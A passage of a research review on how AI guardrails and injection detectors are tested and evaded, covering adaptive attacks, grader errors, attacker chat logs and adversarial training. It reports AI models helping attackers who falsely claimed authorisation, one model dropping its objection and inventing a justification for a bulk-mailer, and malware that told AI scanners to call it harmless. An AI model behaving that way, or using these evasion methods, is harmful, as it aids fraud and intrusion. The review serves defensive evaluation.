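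The makers of HiveTraceGuard-Pro produced these figures with their own test set, and had trained their guardrail on five of the eight kinds of change. It did worst on informal rewording, which was not among the five, missing 30.7 per cent of those requests. The false alarm columns are only roughly comparable, because the original harmless requests included thousands that the team never altered.

The same guardrail can miss many harmful prompts in one test and block too much safe content in another. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 guardrails, found that Google's ShieldGemma models blocked large amounts of safe content and had far more false alarms than misses. By contrast, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that the two ShieldGemma models passed about 95 per cent of harmless prompts but caught only 45 and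 32 per cent of harmful ones.

Different test data probably explain part of the conflict, and the instructions given to the guardrail may explain more of it. Young tried seven instruction templates on the smaller ShieldGemma model, and its accuracy ranged from 48.6 to 69.3 per cent. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point. A published miss rate therefore applies to a guardrail only in the configuration and on the data tested.

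### Tests with new prompts

Young tested ten openly available guardrails on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new, so no guardrail could have seen them before. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3 per cent, but it scored 91.0 per cent on the public prompts and 33.8 per cent on the new ones.

Young suspects training-data contamination, in which a model is trained on questions later used to test it and can then score well by recalling the answers. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because guardrail developers need many harmful prompts and often take them from public collections.

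The drop in accuracy is misleading for some guardrails, however, because the two sets of prompts differ in composition. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, so a guardrail that passes nearly everything still gets many of them right. Only ten of the new prompts are harmless. Young's totals are detailed enough to work out what share of the harmful prompts each guardrail caught (all figures in per cent):

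| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

The ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point fall in accuracy isn't evidence that the new attacks were harder for it to detect. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set, and in 11.1 per cent of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Young still takes its gap in accuracy, which was the smallest, as a sign of good generalization.

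Contamination could explain the large drops, but so could differences between the prompts. Many of the public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while most of the new ones give a professional or personal reason. Across all ten guardrails, 87 per cent of the harmful prompts with a business setting got through, compared with 8 to 24 per cent in the categories of JailbreakBench, a public collection of mostly direct requests. Since the text alone rarely shows whether such a reason is genuine, these prompts would be harder even for a guardrail that had never been trained on a public benchmark.

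Some of the labels are debatable too. One prompt in the attack categories is a question about how an organisation would detect and counter a disinformation campaign, and another is a request for a late refund after a death in the family. Young reports close agreement between annotators, but a guardrail whose policy covers violence and weapons wouldn't be expected to flag a refund request. Young also acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles expected to succeed, and says the study can't prove contamination. To isolate contamination, a tester would need new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty.

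*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used activation probes to show that scores can mislead even when no test prompt appears in the training data. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 collections of malicious and harmless inputs, totaling about 105,000 examples. Researchers normally train on part of each collection and test on the rest. Fomin instead left out one collection at a time, trained on the other 17 and tested on the one left out.

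The tests measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 in the normal test to 0.912 in the stricter one, so the share of such pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4 per cent to 8.8 per cent. Across four language models, the normal test overstated the AUC by 0.080 to 0.165.

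One likely reason is that each collection has a recognisable style. Eleven of them contained only malicious or only harmless examples, so a probe could classify those examples correctly just by recognising the collection. A separate classifier identified the collection an example came from with 96.6 per cent accuracy. The effect was clear in a large archive of harmless emails from the company Enron. A probe trained on some of these emails classified 99.2 per cent of a held-back set correctly. A probe trained on none of them classified 82.6 per cent correctly, so it flagged about one harmless email in six. Even so, switching off the 14 internal features that Fomin identified as shortcuts barely changed the results, so shortcuts of this kind may not be the main cause.

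Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 27.1 per cent of their Russian prompt-injection test set also appeared in their guardrail's training data. The guardrail missed 4 of the 4,417 attacks in that test. On a small test set that they used only once, after the model was final, it missed 9.0 per cent of harmful requests, fewer than the 11.4 and 20.6 per cent it missed on two sets used during development. But it also flagged 40 of the small set's 71 harmless replies, or 56 per cent, compared with 4 and 19 per cent on the two development sets. Testing on new data can reveal false alarms as well as misses, but a test made up almost entirely of harmful prompts would not show the false alarms.

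### Tests in which the attacker adapts

Even a test set that no developer has seen measures an average over inputs that someone chose in advance, while an attacker needs only one input that works. Suppose a filter blocks 98 of 100 phrasings of a harmful request. A fixed test that samples these phrasings evenly will report a miss rate of about 2 per cent. An attacker who finds one of the two remaining phrasings can use it every time until the operator notices. If m(x) is 1 when the filter misses input x and 0 when it catches it, then

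fixed test: average of m(x) over the test set

persistent attacker: maximum of m(x) over all inputs that still serve the attack

Fixed tests also make a defence look stronger than it is because their prompts usually come from attacks on earlier systems and were not written to exploit the new defence's particular weaknesses. Developers often use the same attacks to design or train the defence.

In image recognition research, Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting altered inputs in 2017 and defeated all ten with adaptive attacks, which take the detector into account. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences, even though the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Developers' own adaptive tests are therefore weak evidence that a defence works if the attacks were not thorough.

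Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in defences for language models, in work presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked 12 recent defences, using methods suited to each. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks had success rates above 90 per cent against most of them.

Four of the 12 defences were stand-alone detectors for prompt injection. The researchers tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an AI agent with access to tools such as email and calendars. An attack succeeds if text planted in material the agent reads gets past the detector and makes the agent carry out the attacker's task. The results below, in per cent, are for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the column heading names another model:

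| Detector | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |

The adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard in 71 per cent of scenarios, the lowest rate among the four detectors, even though PIGuard looked perfect against the fixed attack. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a detector, so that test could not show whether any of the detectors helped.

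Compared with using no detector, PromptGuard made no difference to the success rate of adaptive attacks against GPT-5 Mini, while PIGuard reduced it by about a third. The success rate with Protect AI's detector was higher than with no detector, but the researchers left out some attack tasks for that detector, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed from 74 per cent to 39 per cent.

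People did even better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent.

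Separately, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, tested six detectors and reported that evasion reached 100 per cent in some cases.

### What a high success rate does and doesn't show

The results from Nasr and colleagues are strong evidence that none of the four detectors reliably stops a well-resourced attacker, but much weaker evidence about how many attacks a detector would stop in daily use. The attackers could make up to 800 attempts per scenario and saw the detector's verdict and confidence score after each one. An operator need not allow that many attempts or provide that feedback. The researchers chose not to assess how hard each defence was to break, because they held that a secure design should not depend on the attacker being weak.

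Withholding information about the defences would not have been enough, though. Participants in the contest could watch the agent's actions but did not know which defence they faced, or whether there was one, and they still broke every scenario. The detectors did slow attackers down. Successful runs against the undefended Gemini agent took a median of 13 attempts, compared with 21 to 46 when a detector was present. The extra attempts are a small obstacle for an automated attacker, but they could matter if the operator is watching for repeated failures.

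Some of the difference between fixed and adaptive tests comes from repetition alone. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1 per cent, the chance of at least one miss is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 99.97 per cent after 800. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and a filter may block every version of a weak attack. But the formula shows that even a filter with a very low miss rate can fail if an attacker keeps trying. Nasr and colleagues did not separate the effects of learning and of making more attempts.

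Results depend just as much on how success is defined. The contest result of 100 per cent means that at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. The share of individual submissions that succeeded was far lower, and in the scenario that used PromptGuard it ranged from 1.0 to 23.8 per cent depending on the model. For the model with the 23.8 per cent rate, the rate without the detector was only 9.3 per cent. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part in each challenge and how much practice they had. Success per submission is therefore a poor measure of a defence when participants choose what to attempt.

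Nasr and colleagues' conclusion also doesn't cover designs in which the agent sets its plan before reading any untrusted material. They left these out because planted text could not change the plan in most of their scenarios. They doubt that combining detectors would solve the problem, but the figures above are for single detectors.

### When the grader is wrong

Jailbreak tests are harder to score than tests of whether an agent sends an email it shouldn't. A sent email leaves a clear record, but scoring a jailbreak test requires judging whether the model's answer is harmful. Most studies leave this judgment to an automatic grader, which is itself a filter and can make the same kinds of mistakes.

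*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared graders with human judgement on answers that four language models gave when attacked. One grader flagged answers as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of these but judged only 1,437 (22 per cent) harmful. On a balanced selection from this set, four other graders did little better than chance. This result overstates how bad graders are in general, because the set contains only flagged answers and so leaves out the many plain refusals that any grader would get right.

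Errors of this kind can change which attack looks strongest. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects a reported success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also judge harmful. In one comparison, an attack that makes very many attempts had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. With each extra attempt, the grader could mistakenly flag another harmless answer.

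Graders can also miss real successes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both precision and recall, the share of harmful answers that a grader flags. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models acting as graders had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The number of successes a study reports is

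reported successes = real successes × recall / precision

For every 100 real successes, a study that used the classifier would count about 117, and one that used the chat model with the lowest recall would count 6 or 7. Two studies of the same attack could therefore publish success rates that differ more than tenfold. Attackers can also fool graders deliberately. When Gao attacked the classifier with full knowledge of its parameters, the classifier labeled 21 of 30 answers harmless after having correctly and confidently flagged all 30 as harmful.

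This problem does little to weaken the detector results from Nasr and colleagues, because success in those tests depended on what the agent did, and the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. Young's figures don't depend on a grader either. They record only the guardrail's verdict, so some of the inputs it missed may not be working attacks.

### Newer tests that measure effort

Nearly every system eventually fails, so some independent testers now report how much work it took to break each one. In a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads a red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, said the team had broken the safeguards of every system it tested. For some models, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The time also varied by subject: about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.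 The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise describes safeguards as improving but still vulnerable. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the same team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold between models. The testers jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they found no universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests, below an estimated $14,000. That minimum reflects only the attacks FAR.AI tried, and a better attack could lower it.

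These tests cover whole products, whose safeguards may include the model's trained refusals as well as filters. They show that strong protection is possible and that it varies greatly between companies, but they don't measure how much of that protection comes from the filter. Independent figures for commercial filters alone are harder to obtain. Young excluded commercial filters because the providers' terms of service restrict adversarial testing.

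### What a good test reports

A useful report of an adaptive test states what the attackers knew, what they saw after each attempt and how many attempts they had. It gives their success rate after different numbers of attempts, so that an operator who blocks accounts after ten failures can find the rate for ten attempts. It also gives the rate with the filter switched off, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the filter or the model behind it stopped an attack.

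A filter's miss rate and false alarm rate have to be measured at the same threshold. Among the products Fomin tested, one detector caught 99.8 per cent of attacks but flagged 82.4 per cent of harmless inputs, which makes it useless in practice. PromptGuard 2 flagged only 0.4 per cent of harmless inputs but caught just 37.3 per cent of indirect prompt injections. The harmless inputs should include some that resemble attacks, such as security questions or text with unusual spelling, because testing only easy examples understates the false alarm rate.

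A report should also say where the test data came from, whether the filter's developers had access to it, and who or what judged success. Gao recommends that studies using an automatic grader publish its precision and recall on a sample labeled by people and check whether an attacker can fool it.

A good summary might read as follows, using invented figures. Attackers who could see only whether the filter had blocked them succeeded in 12 of 50 scenarios within ten attempts, and in 31 within 200 attempts. With the filter switched off, they succeeded in 44 within 200 attempts. At the threshold used in the attack tests, the filter flagged 0.5 per cent of a week's harmless customer messages.

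The summary should also include the margin of error, which is large in small tests. For 31 successes in 50 scenarios, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 74 per cent. Even if a filter catches all 100 altered inputs in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, because a filter with that miss rate would get a perfect score one time in 20. This limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test set, and an attacker instead looks for inputs that the filter gets wrong.

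## What do attackers do in practice?

Most recorded attackers get past filters by simple means, such as cropping a logo, wearing a mask or telling an AI model that they have permission. The calculated attacks that dominate research are rarely recorded. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) presents evidence of this from companies that run filters. Gradients measure how much each part of an input affects a model's score, and most laboratory attacks use them to choose what to change. The team also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients.

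### Demonstrations by researchers

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. In 89 per cent of them, the researchers tested only neural networks, and in 80 per cent they used standard benchmark data. Such work shows what is possible against a model, but a criminal has to get past a whole product and usually can't see inside it.

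A few researchers have attacked commercial products, and Vassilev and colleagues summarise several cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Palo Alto Networks reported evading two detectors, one for traffic between malware and its operators and one for web addresses generated by networks of hijacked computers. Researchers found a single method of evading Cylance's malware detector that works across many different files. Others used a substitute model to evade Proofpoint's email protection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, none of these demonstrations led to attacks in the wild. The demonstrations prove that skilled people could evade products on the market, but they don't measure how many criminals try to do so.

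### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The best-known field evidence comes from the commercial phishing detector described earlier, which passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Vassilev and colleagues report that Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and the researchers saw no sign that they had used optimisation.

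It is tempting to divide 100 by 4,600 and conclude that about 2 per cent of phishing pages evade the detector. But the pool contains only pages that scored close to the threshold. It leaves out altered pages that the detector confidently caught, which are failed evasions, and altered pages that it confidently passed, which are the most successful ones. Two invented months, each with 10,000 altered pages, show how much this matters:

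| | Confidently caught | Uncertain | Confidently passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Month A | 9,890 | 100 | 10 |
| Month B | 4,900 | 100 | 5,000 |

The detector confidently passed 0.1 per cent of the altered pages in month A and 50 per cent in month B. Someone who examined only the uncertain pages would find 100 altered ones each month.

Even the share within the pool is unclear. In slides presented in 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues reported about 9,000 uncertain samples for July 2022 alone. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data, and the team examined only a small subset of the rest, so the 100 pages are a minimum.

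The pool may also be unrepresentative of attackers' methods. Someone who could calculate an attack would probably aim for a score well on the benign side of the threshold, as Biggio and colleagues assumed, so their pages would never reach the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove real attackers don't use gradients.

In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) found that people recognised these attackers' evasive pages as phishing more easily than ordinary phishing pages. One group of 235 participants judged 28 of the 100 evasive pages along with others that the researchers had altered themselves, and another group of 235 judged ordinary phishing pages. Three of the researchers' four kinds of alteration deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing did, so attackers could have made more convincing pages.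 However, the pages in the uncertain pool may be cruder than those that passed the detector outright.

### Phishing pages that detectors missed

A newer study avoids part of this problem by including pages that detectors missed. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2025), Ji, Lee and colleagues collected about 451,000 phishing pages from addresses that banks, security companies and internet providers had reported between 2021 and 2023. They ran published detectors on these pages and reviewed 6,000 misses by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors.

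Four of the six look for a known brand's logo on a page. The table shows what the reviewers saw in the pages these four missed, in per cent:

| Detector | Logo or page visibly changed | Of these, outdated logo | Logo resembled the real one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PhishIntention | 55.5 | 15.4 | 44.5 |
| Phishpedia | 73.6 | 19.4 | 26.4 |
| PhishZoo | 35.1 | 0.8 | 64.9 |
| Involution | 76.0 | 10.2 | 24.0 |

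The middle column is also a share of all misses. For three of the four detectors, most misses involved a visible change, such as a different colour or a missing logo. PhishZoo is the exception, but it also flagged 94 per cent of harmless pages, so its misses are weak evidence of what would evade a usable filter.

These figures don't show what the attackers intended. Outdated logos account for about a quarter of the visible changes that PhishIntention and Phishpedia missed, but a fraudster who uses an old logo may just have an old copy. There is also no sign that the attackers were targeting these particular detectors. The study shows which pages get past such detectors, whether or not anyone designed them to.

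Ji and colleagues suspect that some of the pages with genuine-looking logos contain subtle manipulation. Phishpedia, for example, treats a logo as a match if its similarity to a stored one reaches 0.83. Of 206 pages it missed despite locating a genuine-looking logo, 190 scored between 0.6 and 0.83. This is weak evidence of manipulation, because a missed logo must score below the threshold, and a genuine-looking one would probably score fairly high even if unaltered. Closer analysis of a fake Facebook logo did find changes in areas that may affect a detector but that people are less likely to notice. Some attackers may therefore be using subtler methods, but the study can't establish how many.

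### Impersonation at identity checks

In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for several US state workforce agencies. According to Vassilev and colleagues, people wore masks, used deepfakes (AI-generated likenesses), or presented images and videos of someone else. They were trying to claim COVID-19 pandemic unemployment benefits.

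Vassilev and colleagues classify these attempts as evasion, but these attempts differ from the small alterations that researchers study, which leave a face recognisable to people but cause the software to misread it. An impersonator shows the software a different face. If a fraudster holds up a video of the person whose identity they have stolen, the software may correctly match the face to the document but wrongly accept that this person is present. Training the software to ignore faint changes in pixels would not correct that error, but checking whether a live person is in front of the camera might.

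The figure of 80,000 includes only attempts that ID.me noticed, so it doesn't give a success rate either. At least one fraudster got through. US prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had verified fake driving licences through ID.me while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. This fraud became public through a criminal case, so similar frauds that nobody prosecuted would be missing from the record.

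### What attackers' prompt logs show

The Cisco Talos analysis mentioned earlier, published in August 2026, drew on logs from people who had used AI models for hacking and fraud. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini store a user's prompts on the computer where they run, and Talos collected files that attackers had left behind. Talos calls the collection significant but doesn't give its size or say how it chose its cases. One case has 64 sessions, another has two very long ones, and a third has only instruction files, tools and output, with no conversations.

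Talos found that most of the time, users said they owned the target or were allowed to test it, and the model complied without anyone verifying the claim. Some called the work a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks. In one case, a model helping to build a bulk-mail system objected that the messages implied a relationship with the recipients that might not exist. When the operator replied that the recipients were former users of his service, the model reversed its assessment and added a justification he had not offered.

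A few operators did more planning than a false claim requires. One group divided an intrusion among more than a dozen AI agents, so that no agent had the whole objective and no single request looked like an attack. Talos found little or no sign that the models refused. Dividing the work did not require calculating how a filter scores text.

Models sometimes refused. One required proof of authorisation before testing a company's systems, and another refused to build a form for stealing passwords. But refusals often came too late or had little effect. One model began refusing a man who was building tools to overwhelm websites with traffic only after delivering the basic version. Another user switched to a model without such restrictions after being refused.

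Talos concludes that guardrails gave little protection. The logs support this for the cases described, but we can't calculate a miss rate from them because nobody knows how many similar requests the models refused. They also don't distinguish the effect of the model's refusal training from that of any filter around it. Some of the users may have been doing legitimate work. One listed the permitted targets of what appeared to be a real bug bounty, and Talos says it is often hard to tell whether such a description is true.

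Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that the hackers had exposed these files online by accident. People who do this are probably less careful than average, and they may also be less careful about how they approach a model. They are not necessarily less skilled, though, as Talos describes some of the users as advanced.

### Is sophisticated evasion rare or just unrecorded?

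Attackers may seldom use sophisticated evasion because simpler methods are enough, or they may use it without anyone noticing. Both could be partly true.

The main reason to think calculated attacks are rare is their cost. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that a calculated attack needs information that is hard to get. A spammer on Facebook, for instance, may get only delayed feedback and may not know whether a filter caused it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about filters for network traffic, which outsiders normally can't query. It also cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients against these filters.

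Simple changes can also work as well as calculated ones. Ji and colleagues altered logos on copies of well-known sites and gave the copies misleading web addresses. The detector Phishpedia caught 67.7 per cent of the copies with the original logo, 58.8 per cent of those with subtle, calculated changes and 53.0 per cent of those with visible edits. A stronger calculated attack might have done better, but an attacker who gets this result from ordinary image editing has little reason to develop one. Attackers can also use expertise instead of calculation. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of the field.

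Even an attempt aimed directly at AI filters was basic. The security company ReliaQuest describes malware discovered in June 2025 that contained a written instruction for AI security tools to report it as harmless. The instruction did not work on updated models.

Sophisticated attacks may be missing from the record because a successful evasion raises no alarm. Suppose each such attack has a 1 per cent chance of coming to light, independently of the others. The chance that 300 attacks leave no record is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. An empty record would therefore be compatible with a few hundred attacks, and with many more if the chance of discovery were lower. The attackers most capable of calculated evasion are probably also the best at avoiding discovery.

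The evidence from Talos and from Ji and colleagues partly answers this objection. Both collections include successful attacks because neither relied on the filter to notice them, and most of the successes with an identifiable method were simple. Simple methods therefore probably account for most everyday evasion. The evidence is much weaker for well-funded attackers who choose their targets and remove their traces afterwards, because they would rarely appear in either collection.

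The cost argument may also be getting weaker. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the main expense of such an attack was engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature, rather than the optimisation. In Talos's logs, AI models did other kinds of engineering for people who could not have done it themselves. If the same help makes evasion tools cheap to build, past records will be a poor guide to what attackers do next.

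### What each explanation implies for defenders

If sophisticated evasion is rare because it is unnecessary, defenders should deal with the simple methods first. A phishing filter should have an up-to-date logo collection and be tested on cropped, blurred and recoloured images. An AI model should not treat an unsupported claim of permission as proof. Apruzzese and colleagues see value even in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. Raff, Benaroch and Farris go further and argue that most real applications may have no immediate need for models hardened against adversarial attacks. Hardening takes considerable resources and reduces accuracy, and other design choices may remove the risk.

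If successful evasion mostly goes unrecorded, the first priority is to find out what the filter misses. An operator can examine a random sample of the inputs the filter passed, including those with confident scores, and trace each confirmed fraud or break-in back to the filter's verdict. This requires keeping the original inputs, which creates privacy risks. Apruzzese and colleagues also call for forensic methods that could reveal whether someone had calculated an alteration.

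Most organisations have good reason to defend against simple attacks first, because these certainly occur and often work. Reviewing a small random sample of the inputs that the filter passed is still worth the expense, because otherwise an operator can't tell whether other attacks are also getting through. A bank or government agency that expects determined attackers should put more effort into this review and rely less on public reports of attacks.

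## How robust can a single filter be made, and at what cost?

Developers can make a single filter much harder to evade, but nobody has found a way to make one dependable against an attacker who can reword freely. DARWIN-Guard, a guardrail from July 2026, missed 5 per cent of the harmful prompts in public benchmarks, compared with 15 per cent for the model its developers started from. When they tested it on kinds of attack left out of its training, it missed 26 per cent of the prompts.

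Many proposed defences have failed against stronger attacks. Vassilev and colleagues identify three that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Each reduces accuracy, requires more computing time, or both. Detecting altered inputs is just as difficult as classifying them correctly, according to research they cite. Lowering the threshold is the easiest measure to apply, but it causes more false alarms.

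### Training on the worst case

Training adjusts a filter's parameters, written θ, to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the scores get further from the correct labels. Ordinary training reduces the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training reduces the average loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce:

minimise over θ: average of [the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ; x + δ, y)]

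Here x is an input, y is its correct label, δ is a change to the input and L is the loss. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews research on robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with this formulation. In practice, an attack searches for the change that most increases the current filter's loss, a training step adjusts the filter's parameters to reduce that loss, and the cycle repeats.

The two linear filters used as examples earlier show the effect. When an attacker changes every feature by 0.1, the score can fall by 5 for filter A, which has 1,000 weak features, but only by 0.5 for filter B, which has ten strong ones. For a harmful input, a standard choice of loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)):

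| One harmful email | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score, unaltered | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Loss, unaltered | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Score after the worst allowed change | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| Loss after the worst allowed change | 2.13 | 0.20 |

Ordinary training would favour filter A because it has the lower loss on the unaltered email, while adversarial training would favour filter B because it still flags the email after the attack. Filter B's predictions on ordinary mail are less certain because it doesn't use the weak clues, which is one reason adversarial training lowers accuracy.

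Filter B is protected only against changes within the allowed set. If the attacker changes every feature by 0.5, the email's score falls by 2.5, from 2 to −0.5, and the email passes. The filter's training did not reward correct verdicts on changes that large or on other kinds of change. In the tests described earlier, HiveTraceGuard-Pro likewise did worst on informal rewording, which its developers had not trained it on. Shifting or rotating an image can fool even leading models, according to work cited in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

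The search for the worst change also has to be effective. Nobody can calculate the maximum loss exactly for a neural network, so developers use the strongest attack that is practical to run. If that attack is weak, the loss looks small only because the search missed more damaging changes. *Auto-ART* describes a re-test of more than 50 defended models with a stronger set of attacks. Most of the original results had overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points.

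Running an attack inside the training loop takes much more computation. If the search takes ten steps, each example needs roughly eleven passes through the network instead of one. The filter also loses accuracy on unaltered inputs, and that loss lasts for as long as the filter is in use. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that the ten most robust image classifiers in each of its categories were 4.6 to 15.1 points less accurate on unaltered images than the median ordinary model. The gap has narrowed over the years but hasn't closed.

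More data and larger models help up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites research predicting that the accuracy of image classifiers under attack will level off near 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, partly because some altered images fool people too. It also cites evidence that larger language models are not consistently more robust than smaller ones, so guardrail developers can't rely on model size alone.

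### DARWIN-Guard: new attacks throughout training

If a filter resists mainly the changes it was trained on, one response is to keep training it on new ones. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with an automated attacker that develops new ways of disguising prompts while the guardrail learns from earlier ones.

They started from Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and trained it for 20 rounds. In each round the attacker took a set of harmful and harmless prompts and made up to 20 attempts to disguise each one, stopping when the current guardrail misjudged the result. A separate language model discarded disguised prompts that no longer asked for the same thing. The guardrail then trained on the disguised prompts and the originals together:

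loss = average loss on disguised prompts + λ × average loss on original prompts

The first term serves the same purpose as the worst-case search in adversarial training, but it limits the attacker to changes that preserve meaning. This limit suits text much better than a numerical one, though it relies on a model that can misjudge meaning. The second term keeps the guardrail accurate on plain requests. Qi and colleagues gave both terms equal weight (λ = 1).

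To find out which parts of the design mattered, they trained several variants on the same number of examples. The table gives the average share of harmful prompts caught across nine benchmarks, in per cent:

| Version | Caught |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, before this training | 84.7 |
| Trained on a fixed set of disguised prompts | 89.6 |
| New prompts each round, attacker's methods fixed | 90.3 and 92.5 |
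| New methods too, but not developed in response to the guardrail | 91.7 |
| DARWIN-Guard | 95.0 |

The two figures in the third row are for attackers with 100 and 200 methods. About half of DARWIN-Guard's improvement over its starting point therefore came simply from training on disguised prompts, and the rest from keeping the attacks new and aimed at the guardrail's current weaknesses. Qi and colleagues list a single random seed, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. YuFeng-XGuard, the best competitor on average at 89.0 per cent, caught slightly more than DARWIN-Guard on one benchmark.

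Public benchmarks may also overstate the result. In Young's tests, Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90 per cent of public harmful prompts but only about a third of new ones, and DARWIN-Guard retains whatever its starting model had memorised.

The test on unfamiliar attacks is more informative. Qi and colleagues kept whole families of attack out of training, grouping them by how they work, not how they are worded. These attacks got past an early version of the guardrail 54 per cent of the time and the final version 26 per cent of the time. When the attacker used in training was limited to its initial 50 methods, the final figure was 49 per cent. Training on a growing variety of attacks therefore helped the guardrail catch unfamiliar ones. But the researchers prepared the test prompts once and did not adjust them in response to the guardrail's verdicts, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed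 more than 26 per cent of the time. They also report that newly developed attacks continued to get through, so they argue for further training after deployment.

DARWIN-Guard's false alarm rate depended heavily on the harmless examples. Nine out of ten training prompts were harmless, and half of those were in disguise, so the guardrail could not lower its loss by treating every odd-looking prompt as an attack. Qi and colleagues measured what happened without them (false alarm rates in per cent):

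| Training | Everyday questions | Harmless prompts that test for overblocking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full | 1.2 | 20.0 |
| Without disguised harmless prompts | 18.5 | 41.0 |
| Without any harmless prompts | 41.8 | 75.0 |

Both reduced versions caught more harmful prompts than the full one, so a developer who reported only the catch rate could have presented the worst of the three filters as the best. Even the fully trained guardrail flagged one in five of the harmless prompts in the right-hand column.

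### Randomised smoothing: a guarantee within a radius

Adversarial training doesn't prove that a filter is robust, since a failed search for attacks doesn't mean that none exist. Randomised smoothing can prove robustness to one kind of change. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs an existing classifier on them, and returns the most common verdict. Small deliberate changes tend to disappear in the much larger noise.

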